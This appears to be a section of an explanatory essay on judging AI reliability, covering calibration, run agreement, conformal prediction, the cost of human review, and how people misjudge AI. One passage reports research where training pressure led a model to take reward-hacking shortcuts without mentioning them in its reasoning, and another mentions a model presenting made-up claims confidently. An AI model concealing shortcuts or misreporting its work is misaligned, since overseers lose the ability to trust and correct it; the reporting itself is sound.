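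A badly calibrated model's confidence can still be informative. The model that attempted the conjectures had an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 2 of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a 50% to 59% chance of success, and 3 of the 8 to which it gave 80% to 89%. A mathematician who knew this record could read "82%" as something closer to 38%, though eight conjectures are too few for a precise estimate.

The same confidence figure can also be useful on one task and nearly useless on another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models tried to tell which of several answers came from a teenager. Claude Fable 5 was only slightly more confident when it was right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong. The likelihood ratio for a confidence figure therefore has to be estimated from the system's record on the same task, just as accuracy does.

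These results may be weak partly because stated confidence is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right. Models' internal activity may provide a better signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could extract well-calibrated information about accuracy from it, but that this information was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Developers can use such a signal, but an applicant can't see it.

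When and how a model is asked for its confidence also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence is usually more informative after a model has solved a problem than before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. Kaddour and colleagues saw a slight tendency the other way in programming, perhaps because a finished fix looked plausible to the model reviewing it. When they asked the reviewing model to find bugs instead of asking whether the fix was correct, GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad fixes. This improved calibration but didn't help identify the bad fixes. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 16 points on bad fixes and 8 on good ones, which would help identify them, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

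### Agreement across runs

Another way to measure confidence is to run the system several times and see how often it gives the same answer. This doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, but it takes more computation and requires access to the system.

Answers can differ in wording and still agree in meaning. Suppose five runs on one letter give "3 March", "March 3rd", "the third of March", "8 March" and "March 8th". A program that compares the words finds five different answers, but there are only two dates. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of a language model. It then measures how spread out the groups are:

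semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of runs in each group. For the two dates, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.97. If all five runs gave the same date it would be 0, and if they gave five different dates it would be 2.32.

High entropy is a good reason to suspect an error, but low entropy is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the system misreads the date on 100 of 1,000 letters. On 60 of them the date is smudged, and further runs give different dates. On the other 40 the doctor's 1s look like 7s, and every run gives the same wrong date. Further runs also give different dates for 45 of the 900 letters the system first read correctly.

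| (Invented) | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs disagree | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Runs agree | 40 | 855 | 4% |

Disagreement between runs has a likelihood ratio of 12, much higher than that of the low-confidence mark. But repeated runs miss 40 errors, and fifty runs would not expose them any better than five, because the cause is the same each time. Most models in Wunderlich's car wash test were wrong on every try. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the operator has switched off the randomness in the system's answers, since identical runs may then show only that the software is repeating itself.

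Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, models from three companies made the same forecast of success or failure for 87% of the software tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When the prompt asked them to look for problems, the three agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of their shared forecasts were right. Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to miss the same questions, although the overlap depended heavily on how the answers were graded.

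### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. It guarantees how often the set will contain the right one, even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated. To use it for dates with a target of 90%, the agency would follow these steps:

1. A clerk picks 99 past letters at random and confirms the right date for each.
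2. For each letter, the clerk takes the probability the system gave to the right date and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the right date looked unlikely to the system.
3. The clerk sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For a new letter, the set contains every date whose score is no higher than 0.93, which means every date the system gives a probability of at least 7%.

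If the system gives 55% to 3 March, 38% to 8 March and less than 7% to every other date, the set contains the first two dates. A clear letter might produce a set with only one date. A poor system gets the same guarantee, but its sets are larger and therefore less useful.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new letter comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. There is a 90% chance that it is one of the 90 lowest, and in that case the set contains the right date. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the (*n* + 1)(1 − α)th smallest score, rounded up to a whole rank, and

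chance that the set contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α

This chance is an average over all letters, so it need not hold for any particular kind of letter. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 letters are typed and 100 are handwritten. If the sets contain the right date for 860 typed letters and 40 handwritten ones, the method achieves its 90% overall. But for an applicant whose doctor wrote by hand, the figure is only 40%. The average also covers awards and refusals together, so it may not hold for refusals alone.

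The agency can narrow the guarantee by setting a separate threshold for handwritten letters, if it has enough of them. It can't narrow the guarantee to a single letter, because one letter has no ranks to count. The guarantee no longer holds if new letters differ from the old ones, for example because a clinic has introduced a new form.

Even so, the sets can help a caseworker. If a set contains two dates and only one would qualify the applicant, the caseworker knows to check the date in the letter.

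### Whether explanations help people spot errors

Explanations help people judge outputs only if they make right outputs more convincing than wrong ones. If they make both equally convincing, people will accept more of the right outputs but also more of the wrong ones.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two studies in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with an AI system's advice. Participants saw the system's recommendation, its confidence and one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation showed how features of the application, such as income, had affected the recommendation, while a model-centric explanation gave more general rules. When the recommendation was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that a participant made the right decision, and a local explanation raised those odds by about half.

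This doesn't show that participants became better at recognising right recommendations, because anything that makes people follow the system more often will improve their decisions when it is right. In the loan study, the researchers also chose the applications so that high confidence was equally common among right and wrong recommendations. Confidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, though participants had no way to know this.

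The cases where the system was wrong and had low confidence are a better test. Local explanations made people who don't particularly enjoy analytical thinking less likely to copy the error, but made people who do enjoy it more likely to copy it. There were only 133 such decisions, so the pattern needs confirming. Everyone in the reanalysis saw one kind of explanation or the other, so it can't show whether either is better than none. Cau and Spano note that earlier studies disagree. Some found that local explanations improved decisions when the system was right, while others found that they increased over-reliance when it was wrong.

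Explanations are more useful when people can check them. While preparing the study of financial documents, Sánchez noticed that Claude Fable 5 had combined accurate tables with made-up claims about how the study worked, in the same confident tone. This is a single incident, but it shows why Sánchez wants a "receipt" for each claim, a link to evidence that others can open and check. If the draft refusal states that the doctor's letter reports no difficulty with stairs, the applicant can look for that sentence. The system has made an error if the sentence is missing. Even if the system read that part correctly, it may still have misapplied the criterion.

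### Reasoning that leaves out what produced the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can omit what most influenced the decision, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training put pressure on the written reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the pressure, the mentions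 stayed roughly constant.

These figures show how much less the reasoning revealed after training. If the model never mentions a shortcut it hasn't taken, reasoning that mentioned no shortcut had a likelihood ratio of 0.112 at the start of training, which cut the odds that the model had taken one to about a ninth of their prior value. By the end, the ratio was 0.364, which cut the odds only to a little over a third.

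Training does not always have this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier experiments had mixed results on whether training makes reasoning less informative. Anthropic, like Google, has accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this may have made the reasoning misleading. An outsider usually can't tell whether this has happened to the model behind a particular decision.

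A bad explanation is therefore stronger evidence against a decision than a good explanation is for it. If the agency's system cites a rule that doesn't exist, the refusal is suspect, but a coherent argument from real rules may have little to do with why the system refused. A caseworker can test the argument by removing the sentence it relies on from a copy of the letter and running the system again. If the system still refuses, the refusal did not depend on that sentence.

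## Deciding whether to accept, check or set aside the output

In the invented example, 28 of the system's 244 high-confidence refusals are wrong, or about 11%. Whether that justifies a review depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does, how much time and money a review takes, and how often the reviewer would find the mistake.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check would catch and correct, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of the check. Checking prevents an error with probability *p* × *d*, so it is worthwhile when

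*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrong refusal costs 5,000, including the harm to the applicant, and a review costs 200. If the reviewer catches every error, the break-even error rate is 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%. If the reviewer catches half of them, it is 8%. Even high-confidence refusals are wrong more than 8% of the time, so they are worth reviewing. With a reviewer who catches half the errors, each review prevents about 287 in losses on average, 87 more than the review costs.

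The answer depends on whose costs count. If a wrong refusal costs the agency itself only 1,000, the break-even error rate for the same reviewer is 40%, so an agency that ignored the applicant's losses would not review high-confidence refusals. Rereading the letter might take the applicant time worth 20. Even if rereading catches only 3 errors in 10, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1.3%.

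An error has to be noticed and then corrected, so the share of errors corrected is often the product of two rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that a person corrects 80% of those it flags. Together they correct 64% of detectable errors. If people correct 60% of flagged errors, the total falls to 48%.

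*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a process in which each extra hour spent on a file finds fewer errors than the last, and some errors are never found. It also shows that overloaded reviewers have good reason to check less, because time spent on one file delays all the others. If a backlog doubles the real cost of a review to 400, the break-even rate for our reviewer rises from 8% to 16%, and high-confidence refusals no longer qualify for review.

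A check need not cover the whole output. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts by other AI models, with instructions that made a full check worthwhile at error rates above 4.5%. The reviewer nearly always checked every line or none, switching between the two close to that rate, although partial checks would have had some value. A caseworker with little time could compare just the dates in the refusal with those in the letter.

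### When to start again

The agency can also set the draft aside and decide the case from scratch. Doctors face a similar three-way choice. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the higher one, and test if it is in between.

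For the agency, suppose a fresh decision by a senior caseworker costs 600 and is wrong 5% of the time. Its total expected cost is 600 + 0.05 × 5,000 = 850. A check by the reviewer who catches half the errors costs 200 plus the expected cost of the errors that remain:

| Refusals (invented) | Chance wrong | Accept | Check | Start again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a much better system | 2% | **100** | 250 | 850 |
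| High confidence | 11% | 574 | **487** | 850 |
| All refusals | 21% | 1,029 | **715** | 850 |
| Low confidence | 44% | 2,188 | 1,294 | **850** |

The cheapest choice, in bold, is to accept the output when its chance of being wrong is below 8%, check it between 8% and 26%, and start again above 26%. Low-confidence cases are probably harder for people too, so the senior caseworker may get more than 5% of them wrong. Starting again is still the cheapest choice for those cases unless that error rate is above about 14%.

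*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that whether a tool pays for itself depends on the cost of checking relative to deciding. Checking a field copied from a form is much cheaper than filling it in, but checking a difficult judgement can take nearly as long as making it. If reviewing a refusal cost 500 instead of 200, review would never be the cheapest choice. The agency should then accept refusals with an error rate below 17% and start again on the rest.

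### Reviewers who spoil right answers

Reviewers also change some correct outputs to wrong ones. If they spoil a share *s* of the correct outputs, and each spoiled output costs *K*, a check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *s* × *K* > *c*

If a reviewer overturns a correct refusal, somebody who doesn't qualify gets the allowance. Suppose each such mistake costs 2,000 and the reviewer overturns 1 in 20 correct refusals. The break-even error rate then rises from 8% to 11.5%, so reviewing a high-confidence refusal roughly breaks even. A review is still clearly worthwhile for a handwritten letter, where 23% of high-confidence refusals are wrong.

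Reviewers' mistaken changes to correct outputs matter more as systems improve. If a system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half its errors but spoils 1 in 100 correct outputs raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.5%. An agency can measure both rates by including old files whose answers are confirmed in the reviewer's work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which derives a similar rule for fields in financial documents, recommends reporting how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and how often they change right ones.

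### What it is worth to know the profile

All these calculations need a chance of error for the kind of case at hand. The economist Joshua Gans built a mathematical model of what happens when users know only the average. In Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some places on the line, called knowledge points, the system has the right answer. In the gap between two knowledge points it estimates, by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the other. The true answers wander at random between the points, so the estimates are worse in the middle of a gap. For a task at distance *u* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

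error = *u*(*X* − *u*) ÷ *X*

This is 0 at either end of the gap, *X*/4 in the middle and *X*/6 on average, so long gaps are worse than short ones.

Gans compares the line to a bridge in which the knowledge points are pylons and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge walks 8 of every 10 metres on a long span, so averaged over the walk, the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres long.

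A user who relies on the system for a task gets a payoff of 1 − error/*q*, and one who declines gets 0. Here *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when mistakes are expensive. With *q* = 1, the bridge gives these payoffs:

| | Share of tasks | Average error | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short spans | 20% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Long spans | 80% | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Whole bridge | 100% | 1.13 | −0.13 |

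A user who can't see the spans loses 0.13 per task by crossing, and would do better not to use the system. A user who can see them crosses only the short ones and gains 0.2 × 0.67, or 0.13 per task, counting declined tasks as 0. A user who judged the bridge by its 5-metre average span would cross expecting an error of 0.83 and a gain of 0.17, but would make a loss.

A better system can make the profile less valuable. If the developer doubles the number of pylons, so that the spans are 1 and 4 metres, the error never exceeds 1. Users then gain 0.43 per task by using the system for everything, and seeing the spans adds nothing. But if they respond by giving it work where errors do twice as much harm, *q* falls to 0.5 and the payoffs return to −0.13 without the profile and 0.13 with it.

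The gap between 5 and 6.8 metres depends on the assumption that people's tasks are spread evenly along the line. Developers often train systems most heavily on common tasks, so real users may spend more of their time on short spans. If 60% of tasks fell on short spans, even a user who couldn't see the spans would gain 0.27 per task by crossing. The abstract of a retitled version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), states that losses in use exceed those on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

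The gain from knowing how reliable the system is on each type of task also requires that users can set aside its output for free and that their information is accurate. The agency can't just set aside the output, because somebody has to decide the claim, and a fresh decision costs 600. A mistaken reliability profile could lead users to rely on the system for tasks where it is unreliable. However reliability varies across tasks, accurate, free information about it never makes a user worse off, because the user can always ignore it.

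### Whether human review improves decisions

Experiments give some idea of how well people correct AI output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers used AI agents to repeat the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Both analyses measure differences in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' *g*:

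| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The −0.35 estimate for this shortfall comes from only 171 comparisons, because few studies of generative AI also test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

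The 2024 analysis found a loss of 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people chose from fixed options. It found a gain of 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing, but this was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A refusal is a decision task, so the loss is the result that applies to it.

It mattered more who was better at the task. Combinations beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

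| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 bird pictures, but with hotel reviews they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

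In more recent studies, people working with AI have done both worse and better than AI alone. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people checking facts with AI help were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone answered little more than a third correctly, and even choosing the team's best AI for each question in hindsight would have produced correct answers to only about three quarters. Some reviewers are also much better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a subset outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they picked out useful information that the algorithm lacked.

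These averages suggest that a signature doesn't necessarily improve a decision, but they don't show that the agency should abandon reviews. Its reviewers see only selected, doubtful refusals, whereas participants in most experiments judged every case. They can also check the draft against the doctor's letter, while someone guessing whether a hotel review is fake has little besides the text. Such evidence seems to help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers of court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers using an assistant that cited its sources were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it.

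Dividing the work may be better than having a person and a system both judge the whole case. The 2024 analysis provides little evidence on this, because only 3 of its 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where the work was divided to some extent, though it can't show that the division caused them. The invented agency could use the profile it already has to divide the letters, with clerks reading the handwritten ones and the system handling the typed ones.

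### Rare errors with severe consequences

The 5,000 cost of a wrong refusal is an average. Suppose 1 wrong refusal in 100 leads to an applicant losing their home, at a total cost of 500,000, and the other 99 cost 5,000 each. The average is then 9,950, and the break-even error rate for the reviewer who catches half the errors falls from 8% to 4%. If the agency can identify a group of applicants, such as those behind on rent, for whom 1 wrong refusal in 10 would lead to losing their home, the break-even rate for that group is about 0.7%. The agency should review every refusal in that group, however confident the system is.

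Severe errors are often hard to find. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives the example of engineering calculations that seem fine until the building collapses in a storm. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of AI agents missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. If reviewers catch only 1 severe error in 10, it would be better to give them a specific question, such as whether a letter mentions a risk to life, than to pay for more of the same review.

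An agency that chooses a system by its average score can also miss severe errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a separate ceiling for each critical kind of error, such as reading a payment out of an account as a payment in. A system that might exceed any ceiling needs human review, whatever its overall score. Proving that a system stays below the ceilings takes many test cases, and more ceilings make it harder. If an agency tests five ceilings at 95% confidence each, its confidence that all five hold may be as low as 75%. To be 95% confident of all five together, it can test each one at 99%.

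Vaccaro and colleagues argue that even when AI is more accurate on average, it may be right to keep people involved if they reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors. Most of the experiments in their meta-analysis measured overall accuracy, which counts a disastrous error the same as a trivial one.

Deciding by expected cost also raises a moral objection. At a break-even rate of 8%, an agency that accepts refusals with a 7% error rate knowingly denies 70 of every 1,000 refused applicants money the law entitles them to. The agency or the taxpayer saves money at the expense of those 70 people. The calculation still helps decide which cases to review first, but it is a weak reason to deny a review to someone who asks for one.

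### One flaw repeated across thousands of decisions

So far the rule has treated each refusal separately. But a system can make the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, and then finding one error helps the agency find the others. Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 claims a year using a new system that is wrong about 2% of them, all because it misreads one clinic's form. At 2%, reviewing any single refusal costs more than it saves. Yet the agency wrongly refuses 200 people a year because of this flaw, at a total cost of 1,000,000.

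Reviewing 100 refusals chosen at random would cost 20,000. If the reviewer recognises half the errors, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If finding one would lead the agency to the form that caused all 200 errors, the expected saving is about 630,000 over a year. An agency should therefore check a random sample even when its system is too reliable for routine review. The saving would be far smaller if the errors had unrelated causes, since correcting one cause would not prevent the other errors.

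The sample also has to include outputs that look safe. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the system misreads the clinic's form with high confidence, an agency that reviews only low-confidence refusals will never see the flaw.

A second opinion is also less useful when it repeats the flaws of the first. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models this for scientific papers, some of which rely on the same AI answer while the rest do careful, independent work. If the AI is wrong and careful papers are right with probability *a*, most papers report the right answer only if the share relying on the AI is below 1 − 1/(2*a*), which is 37.5% when careful papers are right 80% of the time. An applicant who is refused and then applies to a second office that uses the same system faces a similar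 problem.

When a reviewer finds such a flaw, correcting the refusal under review helps one person out of 200. The agency also has to search its past decisions for the clinic's form and reopen every refusal that depended on it.

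## How people misjudge where an AI system is reliable

The agency can use its records to work out which refusals are worth checking. Many people who use an AI system have no such records and rely on their own impression of what it does well. Experiments have found several ways these impressions go wrong, and the remedies researchers have tried so far have had mixed results.

### Consultants who did worse with AI

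The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well.

About half of the consultants planned a new shoe for a neglected market by working through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The researchers had confirmed in advance that GPT-4 did such work well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher.

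The other half advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to be enough, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless the consultant guided it.

| | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
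|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting materials | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

On average, consultants with GPT-4 were right about 19 percentage points less often than those without it, who were right 84.5% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is 23%.) Consultants with GPT-4 could have ignored it, and their bonuses depended partly on how well they did. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the point hidden in the interviews, and consultants followed it to the wrong conclusion.

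The last column suggests why the error was hard to notice. Graders who did not know the right answer found recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent, even when they compared only consultants who had chosen the wrong brand, so a coherent recommendation was no sign that the analysis behind it was right.

Access to GPT-4 was randomly assigned, so the experiment is good evidence that access caused the drop. But it included only one task of this kind, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. The result shows that professionals can miss a system's limits in their own field, but not how often ordinary work goes beyond those limits. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might solve the case. The main results describe what consultants did, not how reliable they thought GPT-4 was, so some may have doubted its answer but accepted it to save effort.

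### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied people's beliefs directly. People can't test a model on every question, so they see how it answers a few and guess how it will do on others. The paper calls the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function, written

*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*)

This is how likely a person thinks it is that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, after seeing how it answered question *x*′.

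Researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them a model's answer to a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy had little effect on what people expected of its arithmetic. So the researchers trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of those.

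Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. For random pairs of questions, the program predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. If a model got an easy question right, people learned little about how it would do on a hard one, but if it got the easy question wrong, they expected it to fail on the hard one too.

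Expecting someone who answers one question correctly to answer a similar one correctly is a sensible way to judge a new clerk, but it can fail with a language model. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out which position one footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical question. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment (2025)* found a related mistake. When participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf, their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

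An applicant could likewise trust a chatbot's directions to local help because it explained the rules on appeals so clearly.

### Why a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues show how these guesses can make a better model less useful. For example, two models might both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Model 2 is right whenever Model 1 is, and on many other questions too.

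Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After a few tries, the user correctly concludes that Model 1 can only do arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that Model 2 can do all mathematics.

| | Questions given to the model | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, for arithmetic only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model 2, for everything | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Model 2, with its profile known | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

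A smaller share of Model 2's answers are right, but it gives 100 more right answers than Model 1. If each right answer is worth *g* and each wrong one does harm *L*, Model 1 is worth 100*g* to this user and Model 2 is worth 200*g* − 100*L*. Model 2 is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is unlikely for someone who wants ideas for a party, but normal for an agency that decides on disability allowances. With an accurate reliability profile, the user could get the full 200*g* from Model 2.

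Vafa and colleagues prove that the same reversal is possible for any pair of models in which one is right whenever the other is, as long as each gets some questions right and some wrong. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, so they compared eight real models, using their program to estimate what people would believe about each. For users who rely on a model whenever they are at least 50% confident in it, GPT-4 had the best score. For users who require 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

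This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about answers that turn out to be wrong. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 therefore means the simulated users were only one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4's mistakes than in Alpaca's. No real users chose which questions to give each model, and each simulated user had seen only one answer. The mathematics example shows a real danger, but the experiment does not establish that better models usually do worse in practice.

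### Beliefs that carry over and change slowly

People who use a system every day see many of its answers, so their sense of its reliability should improve. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people learn from this kind of experience. They had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant for three tasks, in random order. The researchers wrote its answers in advance, so they knew its exact accuracy: 30% at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

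Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, provides a benchmark. Suppose a user begins 70% confident in the assistant, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen it give 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones. The user then sees it get 3 of 10 grammar questions right. Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

(7 + 3) ÷ (10 + 10) = 50%

Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the rule prescribes. At that rate, this user would estimate an accuracy near 60% when the true accuracy is 30%. The researchers estimated how firmly people held their beliefs by asking what they would think if the next answer were right or if it were wrong. Participants therefore changed their minds less than their own answers implied they should.

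Participants' confidence in the assistant also carried over from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task 10 points more confident than another participant began the next task 3 to 4 points more confident. Someone who ended the picture questions at 90% would therefore start on grammar about 15 to 20 points more confident than someone who ended at 40%, although the assistant's accuracy on pictures had no bearing on its grammar. Participants who thought the assistant was more accurate let it answer more often, so carry-over can cause over-reliance after a task the system does well and under-reliance after one it does badly.

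Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting expectations between tasks as the rational response, which seems too strict. A system's overall performance is some guide to how well it will do a new task, so a new user is right to carry over some expectations. The mistake is to give them up too slowly when results from the new task come in.

The scripted answers allowed a precise comparison with Bayes' rule, which would be difficult with a real system. But the assistant was always worst at grammar and best at pictures, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task. The 30% accuracy on grammar is also unrealistic, because guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time.

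Participants saw the correct answer after every round, which gave them an advantage over the invented agency's caseworkers. A caseworker who signs a wrongful refusal learns of the error only if the applicant appeals and wins. If few people appeal, the caseworker could sign hundreds of refusals, hear of almost no errors, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the system is nearly always right.

### Whether errors on easy tasks do more damage

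If people expect the tasks they find hard to be hard for an AI system too, an error on an easy task should lower their opinion of the system more than an error on a hard one. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found this effect in people's estimates of accuracy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a Microsoft Research study, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find it in people's behaviour too, but did not.

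The 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth.

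| What participants saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error in ten | 27 cents |
| Three errors in ten | 24 cents |
| Five errors in ten | 21 cents |
| Errors on easy diagrams | 23 cents |
| Errors on hard diagrams | 25 cents |

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but the difference in bids between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones was small enough to be chance. The data don't rule out an effect of about 3 cents. Participants' general expectations of AI did fall slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors also bid less when the errors were on easy diagrams. This last pattern came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

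The average bid also can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those than for complex ones, but could have the same average bid as someone who noticed the opposite. The experiment therefore shows that errors on easy tasks did not put people off the tool as a whole much more than errors on hard ones, but it doesn't show that people can tell which tasks an unevenly reliable tool will fail on.

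The bids suggest that people responded too little to the number of errors. For someone who wants to maximise earnings, a 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25 cents, a difference of 20 cents, but the actual bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill. Even so, the weak response resembles the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found.

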